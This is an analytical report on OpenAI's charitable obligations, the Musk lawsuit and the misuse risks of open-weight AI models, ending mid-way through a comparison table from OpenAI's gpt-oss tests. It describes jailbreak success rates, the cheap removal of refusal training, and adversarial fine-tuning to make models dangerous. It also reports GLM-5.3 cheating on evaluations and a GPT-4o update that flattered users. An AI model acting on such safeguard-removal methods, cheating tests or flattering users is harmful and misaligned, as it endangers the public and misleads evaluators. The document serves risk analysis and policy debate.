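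However, a board could sell access to a model without being disloyal, because it might honestly conclude that the revenue would pay for safety research on the next one. Under the 2015 certificate, the directors would have had to explain why open release was not "applicable", and the cost of research might have been a sufficient reason.

If a lawsuit succeeded, the court would also have to decide what to order. Judges regularly remove directors or order people to return money. A judge would probably be much more reluctant to order a charity to publish weights, since publication couldn't be undone, especially if the directors said the weights were dangerous.

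### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sat on OpenAI's board until February 2018 and, as a director, might have challenged the charity's decisions from inside. When he sued in 2024, first in a California state court in February and then in federal court in August, he was a former donor who owned a competing AI company, xAI. California's attorney general declined to join him.

The central claim was that Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, a legal obligation to use the money only for the charitable purpose he gave it for. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* puts the gifts at $38 million. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss this claim. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that she found the evidence unclear, which is a reason to hold a trial but little indication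 of who should win it.

Jury selection began on 27 April 2026 in Oakland. Claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment went to trial against OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft faced a related claim that it had helped them. According to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), Musk wanted the defendants to hand up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, the court to unwind the for-profit company, and Altman and Brockman to lose their positions. The remedies OPB lists do not include publishing OpenAI's models.

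The parties disputed whether Musk could bring the case at all. MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026) describes an argument over whether OpenAI and Altman had "solicited" his donations. Musk relied on a statute that, he said, let a donor whose gift was solicited sue a charity that misused it. If that reading is right, donors have more power over charities than the general rule suggests.

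Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, told the jury that Musk had accepted the idea of a for-profit subsidiary as long as it supported the nonprofit, but that the subsidiary had taken over and enriched insiders and Microsoft. He compared it to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyers answered that no document supported Musk's account of his gifts, and that the nonprofit still controlled the company and had grown to about $200 billion in assets. Musk's former chief of staff testified that he had not heard of any conditions on the donations.

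Openness was a small part of the trial. Musk accused OpenAI of violating its open-source mission. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy replied that if he really believed AGI required an open-source nonprofit, he could have set up xAI as one, but he had made it a for-profit company. This is a fair attack on Musk's sincerity, but it doesn't establish what OpenAI owed the public under its certificate.

On 18 May the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict the same day, OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes her saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding and reports that she said she had been ready to dismiss the claims on the spot.

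Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises. The jurors answered questions only about the time limits, which were two or three years depending on the claim. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* quotes Molo's objection that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust". He was right, but nobody has found OpenAI at fault either. The court never ruled on what "seek" and "when applicable" required.

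Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He insisted that the only open question was when the charity had been stolen, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). There appears to have been no decision on an appeal by early December. The judge suggested that he would struggle, because whether he sued in time is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn factual findings. If he won the appeal, he would still have to prove his claims at a new trial.

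The verdict does not stop either attorney general from suing, since neither was a party to the case. California also gives its attorney general ten years to bring most claims over charitable assets, much longer than Musk had.

### The attorneys general's terms

Both attorneys general had already negotiated with OpenAI. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, which has shareholders but also a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a 26 per cent stake. California and Delaware agreed not to object in exchange for a set of commitments.

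OpenAI agreed in the California memorandum that the company would have the same mission as the nonprofit. The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to any change in the company's mission.

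The terms on safety are stricter. When the company's directors decide safety and security matters, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit board's safety and security committee can require precautions and can halt the release of a model, even one within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board.

The California memorandum does not mention open source or publishing weights. It fixes the nonprofit's mission as the certificate "currently" states it, meaning the amended version without the open-source sentence. One term even favours secrecy, because if the nonprofit needs access to the company's research or intellectual property, the two must arrange it in a way that preserves the property's value. Publishing a leading model's weights would usually destroy much of that value.

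Delaware's terms seem to be similar. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed OpenAI's original plan, compares eight parts of the outcome in both states, none of which concerns open source. The campaign called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan, but still contrary to the charitable mission. It worried that almost the same people sit on both boards. The nonprofit will also receive extra shares if the company's value rises tenfold within 15 years, and the campaign thought this might bias the safety committee towards releasing models too quickly.

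That danger applies mainly to products the company sells. The nonprofit probably has a financial incentive to keep model weights closed, because its wealth depends on a company whose best models rivals cannot copy.

The company must also publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission. Not For Private Gain welcomed this because the Charter promises to help a safer project, but said the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the company's own certificate of incorporation. The Charter would not help someone demanding open weights, because in it OpenAI says it expects to publish less.

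The safety committee can therefore stop OpenAI from releasing a model, but nobody has a clear right to make OpenAI release one. An attorney general who wanted more openness would have to argue that keeping the models closed fails to benefit humanity, and the directors could answer that they judged release too dangerous.

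## How much harm can people do with released weights, and can developers prevent it?

A charity's directors may decide that a model is too dangerous to publish, and a court will rarely question that decision. Whether the decision is right depends on evidence about harm. People have already used open-weight models to break into banks, attack government systems and make sexual images of children, and researchers have tested what other harmful tasks the models could help with.

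Recorded incidents probably understate the use of open-weight models, because only the user sees what a downloaded model is doing. Laboratory tests show what a model can do, but they are a poor guide to how many criminals will use it or how often those criminals will succeed.

### Break-ins at South Korean banks

In late September and early October 2026, somebody broke into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions and stole customer data. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reports that the attacks exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions. Lee (2026), in *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*, puts the number of affected customers at about 25,000 for Shinhan Bank, 119 for KB Kookmin Bank and 89 for Hana Bank, so most of the 68,000 must have been customers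 of other institutions, unless the banks later raised their counts.

The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) summarises an investigation of the method by the US security company CrowdStrike. The attacker used ARTEX, an open-source tool from China that uses AI to look for weaknesses in a system and plan a way in. The attacker relied mainly on a DeepSeek model, v4.1-flash, but also used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), and Grok 4.6, a closed model. The attacker ran GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, a program from the US company Anthropic that lets a model carry out tasks on a computer.

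CrowdStrike thought, with moderate confidence, that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money. Nobody has confirmed who the attacker was, how far the break-ins went or how much data they took.

In a November 2026 report on Chinese AI, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party called South Korea "an early warning". It is a good warning about AI-assisted hacking but weaker evidence against open weights, because the attacker also used closed products. It is unclear whether the attacker ran a downloaded copy of the DeepSeek model or sent requests to a hosted service. If they used a hosted service, they did not need released weights, and the host could in principle have cut them off.

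The security company Deepwatch describes a second campaign, in which suspected Chinese state hackers attacked government systems, supply chains and financial infrastructure in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan. They also combined AI tools, using DeepSeek-v4-pro to reason about what to do and Claude Code to carry it out.

Some researchers think the danger from open models is exaggerated. On 6 October Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, said that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that Lambert saw this as weakening the case for banning open models. The next day, CrowdStrike published its findings on the bank attacks. GLM-5.3 had only a supporting part in them, so Lambert's point largely holds, but a month or so is very little time for an attack to happen, be discovered and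 be traced to a particular model.

The bank attacker had access to GLM-5.3, which US government testers rated the best open-weight model for hacking, but did most of the work with a different model, perhaps because it was cheaper or already set up. A model does not have to be the strongest available to be useful to a criminal.

### Tests of hacking ability

The House committees also relied on two technical assessments of GLM-5.3. The committees wrote that an unnamed American developer had found the model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, a model deemed too dangerous for general release. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to do something the program's owner did not intend, such as reading private files.

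The developer, Anthropic, published its results on 29 September in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues. They found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build exploits from start to finish without human help. Blanco reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has an interest in this result. Others reached similar conclusions about the model's ability:

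- **The US government.** The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published its own assessment on 17 September. It rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work, which is the NIST finding that the House committees cited.
- **Japan's AI Safety Institute.** It found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing attack code as its predecessor, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).
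- **Z.ai itself.** In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company reports the same doubling and adds that the ability "developed faster than we expected".

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, had cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. Moonshot's Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, then did better than GLM-5.2. CAISI gave it 32 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into a working attack. In a simulated attack of 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5.

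The committees went further and wrote that nobody could still assume Chinese models were six months behind in critical areas such as cybersecurity. The evidence on this is mixed. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3, released in August, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, before Mythos Preview came out. GLM-5.3 may therefore match Mythos Preview at building exploits but trail it on a broader set of cyber tasks.

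Test scores for GLM-5.3 also need some caution because the model sometimes cheats, and a model that finds a shortcut to the answer can look more skilled than it is. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes evaluations by the security firm Irregular. The model completed attacks with several stages, but it broke its instructions in separate evaluations. This rule-breaking would probably not deter a hacker from using the model.

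Laboratory targets usually lack a security team that detects and responds to intrusions, so a model that succeeds against them may fail against a well-run bank, though it may succeed easily against a small hospital that has not updated its software for a year.

Defenders can use the same ability. Selected defenders with early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, and Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their systems. Whether defenders or attackers gain more depends largely on how quickly people install fixes and who gets the model first, and releasing weights gives it to both sides on the same day.

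### Biological weapons

There appears to be no public record of anyone using an open-weight model in a biological attack. The main evidence is a laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), which randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. They attempted real laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus.

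About 5.2 per cent of the AI group (roughly four people) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group (roughly five). The difference was not statistically significant.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. These results are consistent with either a modest benefit or none.

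The trial is still the best evidence that knowing what to do is different from being able to do it. In mid-2025, a novice with a chatbot mostly could not do the work of a trained scientist, probably because the main obstacle was a lack of manual skill and judgement. People had worried that a novice could, because AI models had scored well on written biology tests.

Hong and colleagues did not compare open with closed models. But open models trailed the best closed ones at the time, so they probably would not have helped novices more than the models in the trial did.

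That result is less reassuring now, because anyone can download a model that is probably stronger than those the novices used. According to CAISI, the open-weight GLM-5.2 had about the same overall ability in June 2026 as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, after the trial had ended. The trial also involved novices working for a limited time. A trained biologist might need help with only one difficult step, and the trial doesn't show how much an AI model would help with that.

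Leading developers were less confident than the trial's results might suggest. The *International AI Safety Report* update (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened their safeguards because they could not rule out that their new models would help someone make a biological weapon. They tightened security and added access controls and real-time monitoring. A developer that publishes its weights cannot rely on access controls or monitoring.

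### Terrorism

In July 2026, specialists in terrorist use of technology reported results from a pilot of the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. They put harmful requests to 27 language models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. About a third gave a would-be attacker real help beyond what a web search would.

The models refused 57 per cent of requests outright. They answered another 15 per cent after warning that the request was dangerous. When the testers stated a harmful purpose, the models complied with 17 per cent of requests, compared with 42 per cent when the testers claimed to be researchers and asked for the same thing.

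The testers also compared the models' answers about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons with what a competent person could find online. Fifteen of the 27 models gave information beyond that at least once, and nine gave accurate instructions that somebody could follow.

The two safest models were Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, so whether a model was open or closed did not by itself determine how safely it behaved. The pilot included only four closed models, which makes any comparison between the groups rough. The contrast was sharper with two open models whose safety training other people had deliberately removed. They complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests.

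The testers regard their figures as a lower bound because they asked each question once, in text, and accepted the first answer, while real users rephrase and try again. That is reasonable as a measure of how readily the models help, but the figures are not a lower bound on harm, because nobody tried to carry out the instructions and a model with no safeguards can still be wrong. The pilot also covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse that the testers had listed.

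The same specialists keep a record of real cases. By July 2026 it listed more than 30 plots or attacks in which someone had used AI as an operational assistant. Together, these cases were linked to more than 70 deaths and involved at least 11 AI tools. The total combines open and closed tools, so it cannot show how much released weights contributed. The attackers might also have succeeded without AI.

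### Sexual images of children

The clearest harm done with open models is the creation of sexual images of children. Showing this harm doesn't require testing a model's abilities, because making the image is itself the crime, and the image can injure a real child whose face appears in it.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to find and remove child sexual abuse images online, found 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. The count depends partly on where its analysts look and how well they recognise AI-made material, but better detection could hardly explain such a large increase.

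Bengio and colleagues (and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*) report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. "Most common" could mean nearly all or well under half. The share is hard to measure because images posted to forums seldom come with a record of the software that made them. The finding may not apply to the recent surge in video, because Bengio and colleagues were writing about image generators.

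Offenders have an obvious reason to prefer open models, since no host can block their requests or report them.

This harm comes from models that produce pictures or video, so a charity that publishes a language model adds little to it. A charity that publishes an image generator has to treat such misuse as likely, even if the model is small and far from the best available.

### Controls that disappear after a download

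Developers of closed models combine several kinds of safeguard, so that one may catch what another misses. Most of these safeguards work only if users access the model through the developer.

| Safeguard | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer runs them for every user | The user can switch them off |
| Monitoring | The developer can spot misuse and ban accounts | The developer sees nothing |
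| Training the model to refuse | Users sometimes talk their way past it | Users can also remove it |
| Leaving material out of training | The model lacks some dangerous knowledge | Users can try to put the knowledge back |
| Correcting a fault | The change reaches everyone | Old copies keep the fault |

A filter is a separate program that reads what goes into a model or what comes out. A developer can publish one alongside the weights, but a malicious user won't run it. The UK AI Security Institute still sees some value in publishing filters, because they protect good-faith users, such as a school, from accidents, stop some unsophisticated misuse and save other companies from building their own.

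Refusals are part of the model itself, but people can cheaply remove them from a downloaded copy. The House committees put the cost for GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars of computing, far less than training such a model costs. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open text models already exist whose makers have disabled the safeguards, so most criminals would not have to do the work themselves.

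In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but never worked on the safeguarded Claude models. This comparison is useful for judging the two as hosted services, but even a much better score for GLM-5.3 would have given only limited protection against someone who has the weights.

A model's size offers some protection. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, so few people could run either at home. But anyone with enough hardware could run a copy stripped of its safeguards and sell access to it over the internet, perhaps from a country that does not enforce its laws against this.

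A developer can also delay release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. The delay gave Z.ai's chosen security partners a short time to examine the model, but Anthropic's results a month later suggest that it did little to make the safeguards more effective.

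### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Filtering dangerous information out of the training data is the most promising defence for open-weight models so far, because users cannot unlock knowledge that the model never learned.

O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering training data can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model in *Deep Ignorance*, a collaboration between EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several language models from scratch, each with about 7 billion weights. For some of the models, they first removed documents from the training data that could teach a reader about biological threats. They then tried to teach the filtered models this missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats.

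The filtered models withstood up to 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of further training of this kind. The UK institute describes filtering as more than ten times as effective against such tampering as defences that developers add after training. The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects, and filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model.

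Filtering training data has limits. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied to it, for instance through a search tool. Filtering therefore hinders people who already have the right documents less than people who rely on the model's own knowledge. The filter also removed many harmless documents. The models were far smaller than GLM-5.3, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each document, would need much stricter filtering.

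Other attempts at filtering have produced mixed results. Casper and colleagues report that filtering works best when the developer removes a whole field of science or engineering, and that it does little to prevent simpler behaviour, such as writing abusive text, or to remove knowledge of a narrow scientific topic. One group of researchers found a form of filtering ineffective on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Developers often do not disclose how much they filtered or what it cost, so it is hard to tell why results differ.

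Hacking may be the hardest misuse to prevent, because a model needs to understand security flaws to write safe code, and the same understanding helps an attacker. A developer can remove much of virology from a general-purpose model without annoying most of its users, but removing everything relevant to hacking would probably make the model bad at programming.

As a compromise, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it released in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the previous model.

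Moonshot deserves credit for giving up some performance, but its filter lowered the new model's test score by less than 10 points, while the rest of the training raised it by far more. The model still succeeded on about four-fifths of the test. Z.ai's experience with GLM-5.3 helps explain why. The model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and the later training that improved its hacking also made it better at difficult programming. If general skill at coding and long tasks produces much of the hacking ability, removing texts about attacks will leave most of it in place.

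The 81 per cent figure also describes the model as Moonshot published it, and a user could train it further on the missing material. The results from biology may not show how well the model would resist that training, because Moonshot's filter left so much ability intact.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also try to train a model so that later changes do not easily restore dangerous behaviour, but this has worked poorly so far. The UK institute says that people can undo current methods within minutes, using very little data.

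Casper and colleagues think that no defence of this kind can be permanent, because a determined user can undo any safeguard with enough further training. The realistic aim is to make this slow and difficult. That could still be worthwhile, since a lone extremist might give up if the work required a month and a specialist team, though a government's hackers would not.

"Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management" lists 16 unsolved problems in making these models safer, from preparing the training data to tracking what happens after release. For example, researchers cannot reliably predict which abilities a model will develop from a given set of documents, so it might work out something dangerous from material that a filter correctly passed as harmless. Filtering one subject might make the model worse at another. It is also unclear how to filter to the same standard across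 many languages, or across pictures and video as well as text.

Casper and colleagues call for developers to test their own models by attacking them as a real adversary would. OpenAI did a version of this before it released gpt-oss, but there is still no agreed standard for how hard a developer should try, and a weak attempt could make a model look safer than it is.

A developer may also discover only after a long and expensive training run that its filter missed something, and correcting the mistake can mean starting again. A charity that can afford only one large run would then have to choose between publishing a model it knows is flawed and publishing none.

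### Misuse of closed models

Attackers can also bypass the safeguards on closed models. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, skilled attackers given ten attempts could bypass leading models' safeguards about half the time, although the rate was falling. In one public contest, participants found more than 60,000 successful attacks.

When safeguards fail, a developer can still respond to misuse of a model it hosts. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations. They got past Claude's safeguards, and a few of the break-ins succeeded, but Anthropic noticed the activity, banned the accounts and warned the targets. If the hackers had been running a downloaded model, its developer would not have seen the activity and could not have cut off their access.

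Developers of closed models can also correct faults. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then went back to the earlier version, as Casper and colleagues describe.

Developers can also withdraw models whose weights they have not published, and a government can force them to. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A government could not have done this with published weights. Some supporters of open release would see that as an advantage, since an official could misuse the power to withdraw models.

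These advantages help only if the developer uses them. A closed model whose developer never examines its logs is not much safer than one with published weights. Developers can also miss misuse that looks like ordinary work, such as when an attacker asks a closed model for a series of harmless-looking programs and combines them elsewhere.

Strong open models also make the safeguards on closed models less useful. If a closed model refuses one step of an attack, the attacker can do that step with an open model and use the closed one for the rest. The attackers in both of the 2026 hacking campaigns combined open and closed products, although neither is known to have done so because a model refused a request.

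## How far do released models spread, and how much does one more release add?

The harm a new release can do depends partly on what people can already download. A criminal gains little from a second open-weight model that is no better than the first. But if the new model is well ahead of every other open one, criminals get capabilities they could previously use only through a company that might ban them.

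### The lag behind closed models

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found the day a publicly available closed model first scored as high as each open model on a general index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the top open score, 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The top closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

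The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It then grew by a day every day, because nobody published a better open model. Several earlier flagship releases started roughly two to six months behind, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 (71 days) and DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 (130 days). Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

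Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that open models were four months behind closed ones, averaged over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It counted an open model as having caught up once the scores no longer clearly showed that the closed model was better. When it required the open model to score higher, the average lag rose to six months.

Other estimates use different tests. *How far behind are open models?* analyzes 17 benchmarks, separating those with public questions from those with secret ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take.

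| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability of GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| Barry | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
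| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with secret questions | 8 to 10 months |

The longer lag on secret questions suggests that some open models are less capable than their published scores imply. Developers can tune a model towards questions they have seen, and Epoch AI thinks it plausible that developers of open models do this more aggressively.

The lag also depends on the task. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's index when it came out in July 2026. Yet The Wire China (2026) reports that within a day it had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely watched leaderboard for front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). A charity worried about biological weapons would need to know the lag in biology, which could be longer or shorter than the average.

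Some people expected open models to have caught up with closed ones by now. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* based its prediction on a measure much like Raschka's, but on that date open models were still three months behind. They have continued to trail closed models by months, and there is little sign so far that the gap will be permanent or that it will close.

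All these figures compare models that the public can use. Closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept to themselves, so open models probably lag further behind the best models inside the laboratories. The public comparison is more useful for judging a release, because a criminal cannot normally use a model that its developer has never offered to anyone.

### Who uses open models, and why

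In a November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that American companies, from start-ups to some of the largest corporations, widely use Chinese open-weight models. The committees had questioned Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool. They attributed the adoption to low cost, customisation and performance close to that of the best American systems, and concluded that no American open model matched the Chinese ones on both price and quality.

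The committees also found much of this use hard to track. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product that another company buys without knowing the model's origin. Download counts therefore measure use only roughly, because they miss copies that people pass on and count a company several times if it downloads the same file for several machines.

A few developers make most of the open-weight models people use. CFG, a European think tank, concludes that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models dominate open-weight adoption worldwide. Lambert's newsletter Interconnects also calls adoption "brutally concentrated". A small charity's model may attract few users even if it is good, which would limit both the harm and the benefit of releasing it.

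Switching to an open model can save a lot of money. Mozilla found that on 1 September 2026 the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a general index, at 60 per cent of the price, and two points behind Fable 5, at 30 per cent of the price. Mozilla campaigns for open source, but anyone can check the list prices. A firm that spent $10,000 a month on Fable 5 could in principle have switched and spent $3,000. Its real saving would depend on how many words each model used for the same job and how often staff had to correct the cheaper one.

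Lambert explains that costs fall sharply once an open model can do a task, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Many customers, including Lambert, still pay for the closed models. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he expects open models to spread mostly in repetitive automation, such as routine back-office work. For example, a firm that sorts thousands of similar invoices a day has little use for the most capable model.

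### Smaller countries, rivals and states

Governments outside the United States and China often build on open weights because training a model from scratch is expensive. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions. Fifty of the projects are language models, and the developers of 40 of those disclose how they are building them. Nineteen start from an existing open-weight model, 17 start from scratch and 4 do both, so 23 of the 40 depend at least partly on weights released by others.

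A government that uses downloaded weights can also keep its service running after a dispute with the supplier. This mattered more after the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) quotes policy specialist Saif Khan, who thought much of the world would now tend to prefer Chinese open models to leading American ones. CFG warns Europeans that they may only be replacing one dependency with another. The dependency on China would be somewhat weaker, since China can stop supplying new models but cannot recall those already downloaded.

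Some of the best examples of public benefit involve small or specialised models. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model runs on the phone. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. A charity could do much of this work without releasing a near-frontier model.

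Most of these users cannot run the largest models themselves. Even at half a byte per weight, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights need about 1.4 terabytes of memory, nearly ninety times what a 16-gigabyte laptop has. An organisation can rent the hardware, but theCUBE Research, an industry analyst firm, points out that one without the skill to run a model must again rely on an outside host. It can still choose among hosts, which compete on price.

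The cost of hardware also hinders criminals, but less than it hinders poor clinics. A clinic needs a model every day for years, while a gang may need one for only a week and can pay for the hardware with money it steals.

Rival developers and states also benefit from open releases. NTIA, a US government agency that reviewed open models, noted that foreign developers can learn about design and training methods from them. Laboratories had already used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama 2 to build models of similar ability. Armies and intelligence services can also run open weights cheaply on their own machines.

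However, a state with strong developers of its own does not need a charity's weights. Anthropic argues that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret and given only to the Chinese military, and that whether businesses could download it would make no difference. Although Anthropic sells closed models, its point weakens the common argument that open release helps foreign militaries. The states most likely to gain military ability from a charity's weights are those that could not build or buy an equivalent.

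### Marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a framework for measuring marginal risk. It compares open models with closed ones and with older technology such as web search, in six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would attack whom and how.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens, or could happen, without open models.
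3. Establish how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Gather evidence of what open models add, given that existing risk and those defences.
5. Assess how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

An open model that writes excellent phishing emails may add less harm than its fluency suggests. Fraudsters could write such emails before language models existed, closed models can also produce them, and email providers scan messages on arrival, whoever or whatever wrote them. A model that clones voices could add more harm, because there is usually no filter between the victim and a caller imitating a relative.

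Under the framework, researchers who show that an open model will explain something dangerous also need to check whether the same explanation is in a library before they conclude that the release was harmful. They often skip this step. Developers can't dismiss the risk by pointing to the library unless they have checked whether the model makes the information easier to use.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

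OpenAI published the most detailed attempt at such a measurement when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, as dangerous as they could before OpenAI decided whether to release it. Earlier developers had mostly reported how often a model refused harmful requests, but refusal rates are of little use for judging a model that anyone can retrain.

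"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" considers an attacker who has technical skill, specialised data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests, until it refused almost none of them. With some tuning, this training did not reduce the model's general ability.

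They then trained it separately in biology and hacking. For biology, they gave it a web browser and expert questions, and had another OpenAI model, o3, insert mistakes into laboratory protocols for gpt-oss to find. For hacking, they used 264 practice challenges in which the model had to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve hidden text.

They compared the result with a version of o3 that did not refuse biology requests, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

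| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that biologists rarely write down | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about making biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Fixing failed experiments from unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
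| Four outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | About level on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
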